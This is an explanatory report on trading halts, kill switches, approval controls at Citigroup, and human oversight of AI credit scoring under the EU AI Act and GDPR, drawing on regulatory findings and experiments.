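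One trader was using E-Mini contracts as a hedge and entered only sell orders. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), this trader started at about 2:32 p.m. and accounted for an average of 9% of the contract's volume until about 2:51. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller, a fund manager using an algorithm, had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. The algorithm kept selling as the price fell and began to recover. Someone at the fund could in principle have stopped it at any point in those 19 minutes, but it could continue without their approval.

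The last part of the fall was too fast for a person to interrupt. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, credits its automatic pause with allowing the market to recover. In a separate account, CME Group says the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5 points. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the gap was back to 0.25 points, and the price then rose more than 40 points.

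The software, called stop logic, is meant to interrupt chain reactions of stop-loss orders, which many investors leave in place to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Those sales can push the price low enough to trigger more stop-loss orders. If the next set of these orders would move the price outside a fixed range, which was six points in either direction for the E-Mini, CME's software pauses trading before they execute. It had done this several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

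CME Group says the pause let market participants provide liquidity by entering, changing or cancelling orders. But CME was defending its own system, and a single recovery cannot show that prices would have kept falling without the pause. The CFTC and SEC staff say only that the price rebounded afterwards. Still, the gap narrowed from 6.5 points to 0.25 across the five-second pause, which is good evidence that buyers and sellers came back during it.

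Five seconds is very little time for a person to notice a pause, find out what is happening and choose a price. Traders who were already watching could have responded, but much of the new liquidity probably came from programs that had time to recalculate their prices. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well that day but could be too short after a major news event. People might need several minutes to work out what an unexpected announcement means.

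Individual shares kept trading while the futures were paused. According to FOW, by 2:45:28 buying interest in SPY, an ETF that follows the same index as the E-Mini, had fallen to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of its level that morning. Some firms' trading systems had shut down automatically, which gave their traders time to decide whether to go back into the market but also removed buyers when sellers needed them.

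The CFTC and SEC found that about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. The others fell further, and a few traded at one cent. Such trades were possible because market makers had posted "stub quotes", extremely low or high prices that met their formal duty to quote but that they didn't expect anyone to trade on. When the real buyers disappeared, sell orders reached these quotes. Sell orders were still reaching them between 2:50 and 2:55, several minutes after the futures had started to recover.

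The NYSE also slowed trading in some shares that afternoon to let more orders arrive, but other exchanges trading the same shares did not slow down. Some market participants told the regulators that orders had moved to those exchanges and met even fewer buyers there, which would have made the fall worse. Others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The regulators left the question open in their preliminary findings. Both effects may have occurred, in different stocks.

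### Limit up-limit down

The SEC and the exchanges first responded with a pause for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every exchange, so sellers could no longer get around a pause by sending their orders to another exchange. The regulators' staff argued in their preliminary findings that such a pause should give both manual and automated liquidity providers a chance to respond.

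The weakness of this design was that the pause began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken order could cause a bad trade and halt the stock. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the replacement the agency approved in May 2012, called limit up-limit down, which stops trades outside a moving price band. For the most heavily traded shares, the band usually runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the last five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105, so a mistaken order to sell at $60 won't trade at that price.

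If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The pause starts automatically, so no one's hesitation can delay it. The band limits trades before they happen, and if that alone has not solved the problem, the pause gives people enough time to read the news, check a position and change an order.

The rule works best when the problem is limited to one stock and prices elsewhere are still reliable. If a faulty algorithm is selling one company's shares, traders can use the five minutes to compare the share price with those of similar companies and place orders to buy. When hundreds of securities stop trading at once, many of the prices traders would use for comparison are missing too.

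### 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015

This happened on 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in share prices around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that E-Mini futures had fallen to their 5% limit before the US stock market opened. Sellers arrived in large numbers at the 9:30 opening. The study's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, shows that the number of shares on offer near the best prices was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products, which are mostly ETFs.

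Limit up-limit down produced 1,278 halts that day, including repeat halts in some securities. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all of the halts to 327 exchange-traded products, but an SEC official quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that such products accounted for more than 80% of them. The official's version is more likely, because the SEC's summary includes a halt in at least one large company's shares.

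Part of the problem came from a human control at the NYSE. NASDAQ and NYSE Arca, where most ETFs are listed, opened electronically at 9:30, but the NYSE's opening process included a manual step, especially on volatile days. The NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. The delay gave people more time to find a fair opening price for each stock, but ETFs that held those stocks were already trading.

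An ETF normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because market makers profit from any difference. If a fund trades at $95 and its shares are worth $100, a market maker can buy the fund and sell the shares. Buying the fund pushes its price back up. But the market maker must know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them as a hedge. According to a separate analysis on Hedge Fund Alpha, many market makers lacked the data they needed that morning and stopped making these trades. Without these trades, a fund's price could fall well below the value of its holdings.

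Five minutes might have been enough to judge a single stock, but a fund that stopped trading at 9:35 could resume at 9:40 while some of the companies it held had still not opened on the NYSE, so traders lacked some of the information they needed to price it. Some funds resumed trading and then stopped again almost immediately. NYSE-listed shares could trade elsewhere before their official opening, so some prices were available, but a market maker might not have trusted them enough to risk its own money.

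The halts also slowed the recovery. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) counts 773 halts caused by prices rising to the top of the band and 505 caused by prices falling to the bottom, so about 60% of that day's halts stopped prices from going up. One reason was that the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading. Suppose the early band allowed a fund to fall 10%, from $100 to $90. If the normal 5% band then applied around the new price, the fund could rise only to $94.50 before reaching the limit, even if its holdings were still worth $100.

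BlackRock, which manages ETFs and so had an interest in how the market treated them, argued that the halts had impaired the trading that keeps ETF prices in line with the value of their holdings. It estimated that about a fifth of US exchange-traded products had been halted at some point. But the halts did not start the fall. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy found that a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity caused the ETF pauses. Funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to be halted. Heavy selling in a thin market therefore caused many of the halts, which then made it harder for buyers to return.

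A market-wide pause might have worked better, but it never happened. Under the exchanges' rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index would have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes. SPY, the largest ETF that follows the index, fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2% because it still used the previous Friday's closing prices for companies that had not yet opened on the NYSE. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's reprint, the fall was about 8% when calculated from current trade prices.

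A 15-minute market-wide pause would have stopped the ETFs along with the shares they held, and given the NYSE time to collect opening orders. It could also have frightened investors into selling more when trading resumed, so the outcome is uncertain. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that exchanges' inconsistent responses had made the day's problems worse, and that the exchanges were moving towards common procedures. InvestmentNews describes a survey in which ETF providers, market makers and exchange officials broadly agreed that limit up-limit down should change, but did not agree on how.

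### Suspending AI-driven trading in a crisis

Knight's staff could have found the cause by comparing the code on eight servers. If a trading model has learned its behaviour from data, there may be no line of code to correct, and staff may not be able to tell whether an unusual trade is a mistake or a good response to new information. Finding an explanation could therefore take even longer than it did at Knight. A firm can avoid this delay by deciding whether to stop based on things it can measure immediately, such as losses, positions or the number of orders sent.

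The firm can switch off the model more safely if it only produces trading signals, as in the arrangement ESMA describes, because the conventional algorithms could still maintain hedges and close positions. If one AI agent produces the signals and also manages the hedges and positions, switching it off stops the hedging too. The firm would then need a separate system that could take over the positions straight away.

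The FSB lists gradually returning work to people as one possible form of kill switch. This could suit a fund that trades once a day, since a manager could take over the list of trades the next morning. It would be much harder for a market maker that updates prices for hundreds of ETFs every second, because its traders could not do that by hand. They would have to stop quoting most of the funds or offer much worse prices. A simpler backup program that quoted cautiously and kept the hedges in place would probably be more useful, if the firm had tested it under the conditions in which it would be needed.

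A regulator trying to suspend AI-driven trading across a whole market would face a larger version of the problem. If AI systems placed most of the buy orders, suspending those systems during a fall could leave sellers with almost nobody to trade with, much as happened in some shares in May 2010. The regulator would also have to decide quickly which programs counted as AI. The E-Mini pause did not require that judgement, because it applied to everyone trading the contract.

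A general pause seems safer for that reason, but it would have to cover closely related markets and last long enough for firms to act. Firms would also need to know which systems they would restart. If they all reconnected the same models with the same positions and instructions, the selling could resume when the pause ended. A person at each firm could use the time to lower the model's limits, switch to the backup or keep the model out of the market, but only if the firm had given them that authority before the crisis.

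## Why do warnings and second approvers let errors through?

A person with the authority to stop a transaction won't use it if they believe the transaction is correct. Citigroup, a large US bank, made three such errors between 2020 and 2024: a sale of $444 billion of shares, a loan payment of about $900 million and a credit of $81 trillion to a customer's account. At least one person had to confirm or approve each transaction before it went ahead, and the approvers relied on a screen that hid the mistake or made it easy to overlook. In each case, someone found the mistake later by looking at different information.

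### A $58 million order becomes $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order system had one box for a dollar value and another for the number of share index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

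The trader checked the total, but the field they looked at was wrong that morning. That field normally multiplies the number of units by the index's last closing price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

The order then met several controls, some automatic and some human.

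| Control | What happened | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | Rejected 58 orders | $248 billion |
| Soft blocks in the order system | The trader dismissed them all together | None |
| Final confirmation | The trader clicked "OK" on a total of $196 billion | None |
| Entry to the trading system | Rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
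| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $163 billion |
| Monitoring staff | Nobody raised the alarm before the trader cancelled | None |

The FCA's total of $255 billion for blocked orders therefore includes $7 billion that failed for reasons unrelated to size. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to spread the selling over the day, which limited the damage. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two UK regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

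The hard blocks worked as Citigroup had set them, but they checked each order separately and rejected only those above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that got through were each below these limits, averaging about $670 million. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but Citigroup had not extended it to London. The FCA concluded that this block would have stopped the whole basket. A limit that compared each order with the stock's average daily trading volume would also have stopped it. The London system already applied that limit to orders sent straight to the market, but not to orders sent through the algorithm.

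### 711 warnings in one box

The soft blocks generated most of the 711 warnings in a single pop-up box. The box showed only 18 lines at a time, and the trader could choose "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, counts 65 hard-block messages among the 711. The box therefore mixed orders that the software had already rejected with orders that still needed a decision.

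The FCA criticised the firm for letting traders dismiss the warnings without reading them. But forcing the trader to scroll would probably not have helped much. At two seconds a line, the full list would have taken almost 24 minutes to read, and most of it concerned individual orders. The one line about the basket as a whole was at the bottom. It should have given the total value, but because of the missing price data it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the firm's term for the value of the whole basket.)

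Traders also had reason to treat the warning box as routine. The Prudential Regulation Authority records that, after a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said traders often saw the box because of problems with market data and price limits. Price data was missing on 2 May, so the trader that day may have assumed the warnings had a harmless cause.

That still doesn't explain why the trader clicked "OK" on the final confirmation, which was short and accurately showed the number of orders and a total of about $196 billion. Neither regulator gives a reason. The trader had just seen what looked like the right figure and dismissed a long list of warnings, so one more box may have seemed like a formality. A clearer warning would be an improvement, but the episode is good evidence that a bank shouldn't rely on a warning to stop an error this large.

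The Citigroup case is weaker evidence about soft blocks in general, because regulators investigate cases in which the warnings failed. Traders might heed the same warnings on many other days. Citigroup could not have known how often traders heeded them, since its internal auditors had found in 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in this order system were appropriate.

### Who noticed, and when

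Within six seconds of the order reaching the trading system, monitoring staff had 284 alerts on their screen, one for each order above $25 million. The display linked them all to one desk and one trader. But the team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. When the market fell, the replacement staff called trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, but didn't connect the fall to the alerts.

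A separate risk team was also monitoring trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have shown. The team emailed the replacement desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while using a risk system to check whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown a position of about +$1.1 billion, but it showed −$800 million, and the figure was changing quickly. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and the last one succeeded at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after trading began.

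Senior staff at Knight Capital saw the unwanted positions at once, and most of the delay came afterwards. Citigroup took about ten of the 14 minutes to detect its error. It lost an average of $3.5 million a minute, so it might have lost about $7 million if someone had acted on the first alerts and cancelled within two minutes.

The automatic suspensions did more than the monitoring staff, though one of them was weaker than it should have been. It suspended trading in a stock if the price moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May this control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days later. If staff could have raised the threshold only until a fixed date, it would have returned to 5% automatically.

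### Three people approve the Revlon payment

The trader in London was working alone, but errors can also get through when other people check the work. In August 2020, Citibank, Citigroup's main banking business, meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them about $900 million, even though two people were checking a third person's work (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

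According to the February 2021 judgment of the US District Court in Manhattan, staff entered the transaction in the loan software as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, because this would trigger the interest payments. They then had to keep the principal, about $894 million, from leaving the bank by entering an internal Citibank account in three separate fields. The employee who prepared the payment filled in only the field labelled "principal". A second employee checked the payment and a more senior manager approved it because both also believed that this one field was enough.

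Before the money left, the software displayed a warning that funds would be sent out of the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning did not give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same warning would have been correct for the intended payment, and staff had no reason to stop when they saw it.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and could then only ask the lenders to return the money. Some refused, and the district court let them keep about $500 million, but an appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022, as The National Law Review's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022) reports.

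All three people could have been careful and still made this mistake, because each checked the entry against the same wrong idea of what the fields did. A more useful check would have required the approver to enter the amount that should leave the bank, then compared it with the amount the software was about to send. An approver who typed $7.8 million would have seen that the payment was more than 100 times too large, even while misunderstanding the fields.

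### An $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted by The Irish Times, describes how this happened, drawing on an internal account and people familiar with the event. According to *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), Citigroup confirmed that someone had made an error between two of its ledger accounts but did not confirm the amount.

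In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments totaling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The screen's amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't. A second official, whose job was to review the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error.

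A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the credit appeared in the account. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped a payment of this size from going out. That is plausible for $81 trillion, which is hundreds of times Citigroup's market value, but the same controls might not have stopped a mistaken payment of, say, $50 million, because it might have looked ordinary.

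The second official missed an obviously impossible figure. The Irish Times does not report what was on that person's screen, so it isn't clear whether the zeros were hard to see or the official approved the entry without looking properly. A hard block on the backup screen for payments above $1 trillion would have stopped the error without relying on anyone's judgment. It would never have rejected a genuine transaction, because no customer has a valid reason to receive that much in a single payment.

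### How much does another approver add?

Suppose each approver misses 10% of the errors that reach them. If three approvers make their mistakes independently, all three will miss the same error only 0.1% of the time:

**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001**

On this reasoning, out of 10,000 incorrect payments only ten would get through. But now suppose that half of each person's misses come from a misleading screen that all of them use. The screen hides 5% of errors from everyone, however many people look. Each person also misses about 5.3% of the remaining errors through lapses of their own, which brings their individual total back to 10%. The share that all of them miss is:

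**share missed = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ**

Here *c* is the share of errors that the screen hides from everyone (5%), *q* is the chance that one person misses any other error (5.3%), and *n* is the number of approvers. The table shows how many of 10,000 incorrect payments would get through.

| Approvers | Independent mistakes | Half of misses come from a shared screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
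| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |

With the shared screen, a third approver would catch only 25 more of 10,000 errors, and even a hundred approvers would let 500 through. A bank that tested its approvers one at a time would not discover this, because each would still catch 90% of errors.

Correcting the screen would do much more. Only individual lapses would remain, so a single approver would miss about 526 errors, the same number as two approvers using the misleading screen. Three approvers using the corrected screen would miss one or two.

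The bank could also give the third person different information. If that person compared account balances instead of reading the payment screen, and independently missed 10% of errors, only about 53 of the 10,000 would get past all three. This is roughly how Citigroup caught its error in April 2024. It is also how the London trader found the basket order, since the risk system calculated the firm's positions from its actual trades rather than the faulty field.

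Checking different information helps most before the transaction takes effect. The employee who noticed the account balances could still reverse the $81 trillion because it had not left the bank. A bank could run the same kind of check on a payment awaiting approval by calculating each account's resulting balance and showing it to the approver.

The percentages here are invented, and real ones can't be calculated from the Citigroup cases, which leave out the errors that approvers caught. Public data would not help much either. The Irish Times reports that Citigroup had ten "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, in which it processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can properly compare these figures with other banks', although several former regulators and risk managers considered errors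 of this size unusual.

Automatic controls can also share a cause of failure. In May 2021 Citigroup's London firm sent an exchange more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second. A software bug had switched off the control that should have blocked duplicate orders. The staff who monitored the algorithm relied on notifications from the same control, so they received none, and the exchange spotted the problem instead.

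### Where to set the limits

A hard block in the right place would have stopped each of the Citigroup errors, but hard blocks cannot fully replace soft ones. After the basket order, Citigroup gave the London desk a hard block at $4 billion, the same as in New York. That is almost 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, so the block would not stop an order with one zero too many, $580 million.

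Lowering the hard block to $100 million would catch that mistake, but it would also reject valid trades. The London trader was hedging a client trade of more than $1 billion, so large baskets were not unusual enough to forbid. For baskets between $100 million and $4 billion, someone has to judge whether the size is right, and the bank needs a warning that helps them do it.

For a basket order, that warning should show only the total value and leave out orders the software has already rejected. The software could require the trader to type the intended value before it shows the calculated one, so that the trader isn't reassured just by seeing a number they expect. For orders above some higher value, a second person could also type the intended value, working from the client's original instruction and without seeing the trader's entry.

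A value limit also needs a rule for missing data. On 2 May the basket warning appeared without a value, and the trader could dismiss it like any other warning. The software should hold a basket it cannot value until it can calculate the value or someone works it out from another source. Another source was available in this case, since the final confirmation showed the correct total a moment later.

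Firms must also prevent staff from changing a hard limit by themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to the maximum size allowed in a system that quotes prices to clients. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that these changes required a risk committee's approval, which the traders had not obtained and did not know they needed. The software enforced the limit but let the traders change it, because the approval requirement existed only in a written policy.

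### When a hard block stops a valid transaction

The $81 trillion error began because the bank had no normal way to release four legitimate payments once staff had cleared them.

Something similar had happened at Citigroup in London in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million limit for a single order. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent it again, but did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The first part of the purchase, for 2 million shares with no limit on price, went through alone and pushed the price up. The price fell back the next morning and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

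The 2018 loss came from how staff handled the rejection, not from anyone entering the wrong amount. Their system did not show that the two orders belonged together or rank its alerts by size. Citigroup later changed its software to split large orders so that they stayed within each exchange's limits.

If a bank processes 100,000 valid payments a day and a hard block wrongly stops 0.1% of them, staff have 100 payments to sort out. If they retype each one and make a mistake in 1% of cases, the block creates one new error a day. It may still be worth having if it prevents a $900 million loss, but the bank should weigh that benefit against the new errors, late payments and extra work for reviewers.

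Most of that problem comes from retyping the payment, which a bank can avoid. Once an authorised person clears a blocked payment, the software should release the original with its amount and payee unchanged. If staff must re-enter it, the software can compare the two entries and reject any difference. RTS 6 similarly allows an exception to a trading limit for one specific order, leaving the limit in force for the next. Backup screens need the same limits as the normal ones, and probably stricter ones, because staff have had less practice with those screens.

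## Do human reviewers correct AI credit decisions?

Citigroup's staff could eventually find their errors because they had a correct amount to compare with. Someone who reviews an AI system's assessment of a loan applicant has no such figure. The lender won't learn for months or years whether the applicant repays, and if it refuses the loan, it will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid. EU law still relies heavily on human reviewers in consumer lending. Experiments suggest that reviewers often depart from an AI system's advice without making better decisions, and that they are most likely to improve a decision when they have information the model lacks.

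### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Commission's online guide *Essential Services* gives the example of software that calculates a score from a person's payment behaviour and income to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. Software that only values collateral or only monitors existing loans falls outside the category.

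According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk classification depends on what a system is for, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Providers can claim an exemption for systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people. The draft also leaves out systems that assess only companies, so a loan officer who reviews AI scores for business loans may have no oversight duties under the Act.

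The amended text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets out oversight duties for high-risk systems and divides the measures by who puts them in place. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, builds some into the software where this is technically feasible. It identifies others for the deployer, in this case the lender, to carry out. For example, a provider might build a screen that shows the main reasons for a score and leave the lender to decide how many cases each reviewer handles. Article 14 allows either kind of measure or both, so some of the oversight may be only a procedural review.

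Whatever the mix, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The lending examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in lending |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the developers had little data on self-employed people, and notice if refusals suddenly double |
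| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Avoid treating a low score as proof that an applicant won't repay |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 620 means a 3% or a 13% chance of default |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approve an applicant whom the system would refuse |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halt automatic refusals while staff look into a data fault |

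Article 14 does not require anyone to use these abilities on every loan application. It comes closest to requiring prior human approval in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for credit scoring, so it would allow a lender to let the system decide ordinary applications while a person monitors it.

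The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples of such decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

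Article 22 allows a company to automate such a decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For a loan applicant, this usually means a review after the refusal.

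A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off every refusal. Whether this works depends partly on where the decision is really made, which the EU's Court of Justice considered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

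The Court disagreed and held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank that refused the loan was separate from the company that produced the score.

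The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it reached the score. The bank could not explain it either, because lenders generally don't have that information. Under the Court's reading, an agency whose scores play this role may produce them only if one of the three exceptions applies. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring provided the necessary authorisation.

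The judgment makes it harder for a bank to rely on a token reviewer. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications with low scores and an employee refuses 98 of them after a glance at each score. The employee's signature does little to show that the score wasn't decisive. A second bank that investigates each application and lends to 40 of the 100 could argue much more convincingly that its staff make the decisions. The Court did not have to say where the line falls between these two banks, because the link between score and refusal was so strong in the case before it.

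But the bank can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether staff are reviewing properly. An employee might examine all 100 files carefully and find good reasons to refuse 98 of them. The bank would also need to know what the employee looked at and whether any of it could have led to a different decision.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead a reviewer to follow bad advice, such as refusing a reliable applicant because the score is low. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A loan officer might approve an application with an obviously altered payslip because the software marked the documents as complete.

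Some people make the opposite mistake and reject algorithmic advice that is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The same loan officer can make both mistakes, by trusting the model when it confirms their view of an applicant and dismissing it when it doesn't.

A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a model is weak evidence of automation bias. If the model is right about 95% of applicants, an excellent reviewer will agree with it most of the time. Researchers need to test whether reviewers follow good advice more often than bad advice, and whether the advice improves their decisions.

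### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for loans and jobs. In the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. The money grew to 300 units, and the applicant chose how much to return to the lender. The average was 108 units. The hiring task measured how many sums applicants could do in five minutes.

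The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third saw recommendations from a fair model and a third saw those from a generic model. Participants' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those using the generic model that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

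The professionals made little use of the advice. When a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either kind of model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

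Even this weak influence changed who was successful. Professionals working without AI tended to favour women, those using a fair model showed no such preference, and those using a generic model tended to favour men. The fair models did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic models' small influence could change outcomes because it consistently favoured men, whereas the professionals' own stated preferences on gender were almost evenly split and probably partly cancelled out.

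Participants were just as likely to follow a generic model as a fair one, even though they knew which kind they had. This result is discouraging for Article 14, which relies partly on making overseers aware of a system's weaknesses. But everyone with a generic model received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the model more closely without the warning.

In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) says that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim well. Whether oversight perpetuates discrimination depends on what it is compared with. A generic model deciding alone would presumably have favoured men much more strongly than the professionals did, so their reluctance to follow it also limited the harm, though it made the fair models less useful.

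The lending task was also very different from a bank's work. It measured how much strangers chose to return in a game, which may reflect generosity more than the ability to repay a mortgage. The professionals had to pick one applicant from each pair, while a lender can usually approve both or neither. The researchers trained the models on data from only 528 people and did not test them on a separate group.

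A more important feature of the design for judging human review is that the researchers deliberately gave the models only information that the professionals could also see. The professionals couldn't check payslips or question applicants. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of human review when the reviewer sees the same file as the model, but it can't show what a reviewer with better information might do.

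### What earlier studies found

Crowdworkers had similar difficulties in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), where they used a risk score to help predict outcomes in lending and in the pretrial release of defendants. They could not reliably judge the score's accuracy or their own. They didn't rely on the score more when it performed better, and they showed bias in how they used it. These people weren't loan officers, and training might have helped them. The Joint Research Centre's later results suggest that professional experience doesn't solve the problem by itself.

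*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision, which would include approving a loan.

Combining people with AI tended to help when the people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt when they did worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The people who knew more about birds could presumably also tell when the AI was wrong.

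In a field experiment for *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta randomly gave some lenders a way to adjust the output of an AI-based credit model, and found that this discretion improved lending decisions. Working lenders may have done better than participants in a laboratory because they know things about their customers that a model's data leaves out.

All three studies are from before 2025, and lenders and their models may have changed since. Newer evidence is limited, at least in the related field of hiring, where Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by people using AI. Regulators will therefore probably have to apply Article 14 to lenders before anyone has measured well how much the human oversight it requires improves real credit decisions.

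### How selective a reviewer has to be

A reviewer helps if they correct more decisions than they spoil. For a model that sorts applicants into those who will repay and those who won't, the effect of the review is:

**gain = (wrong decisions × share of them overturned) − (right decisions × share of them overturned)**

Suppose a model decides 1,000 applications and gets 900 right. A reviewer who overturns 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones corrects 40 errors but introduces 45 new ones, so the lender ends up with five fewer correct decisions than the model made alone. The model makes nine times as many right decisions as wrong ones, so to break even, the reviewer must be nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

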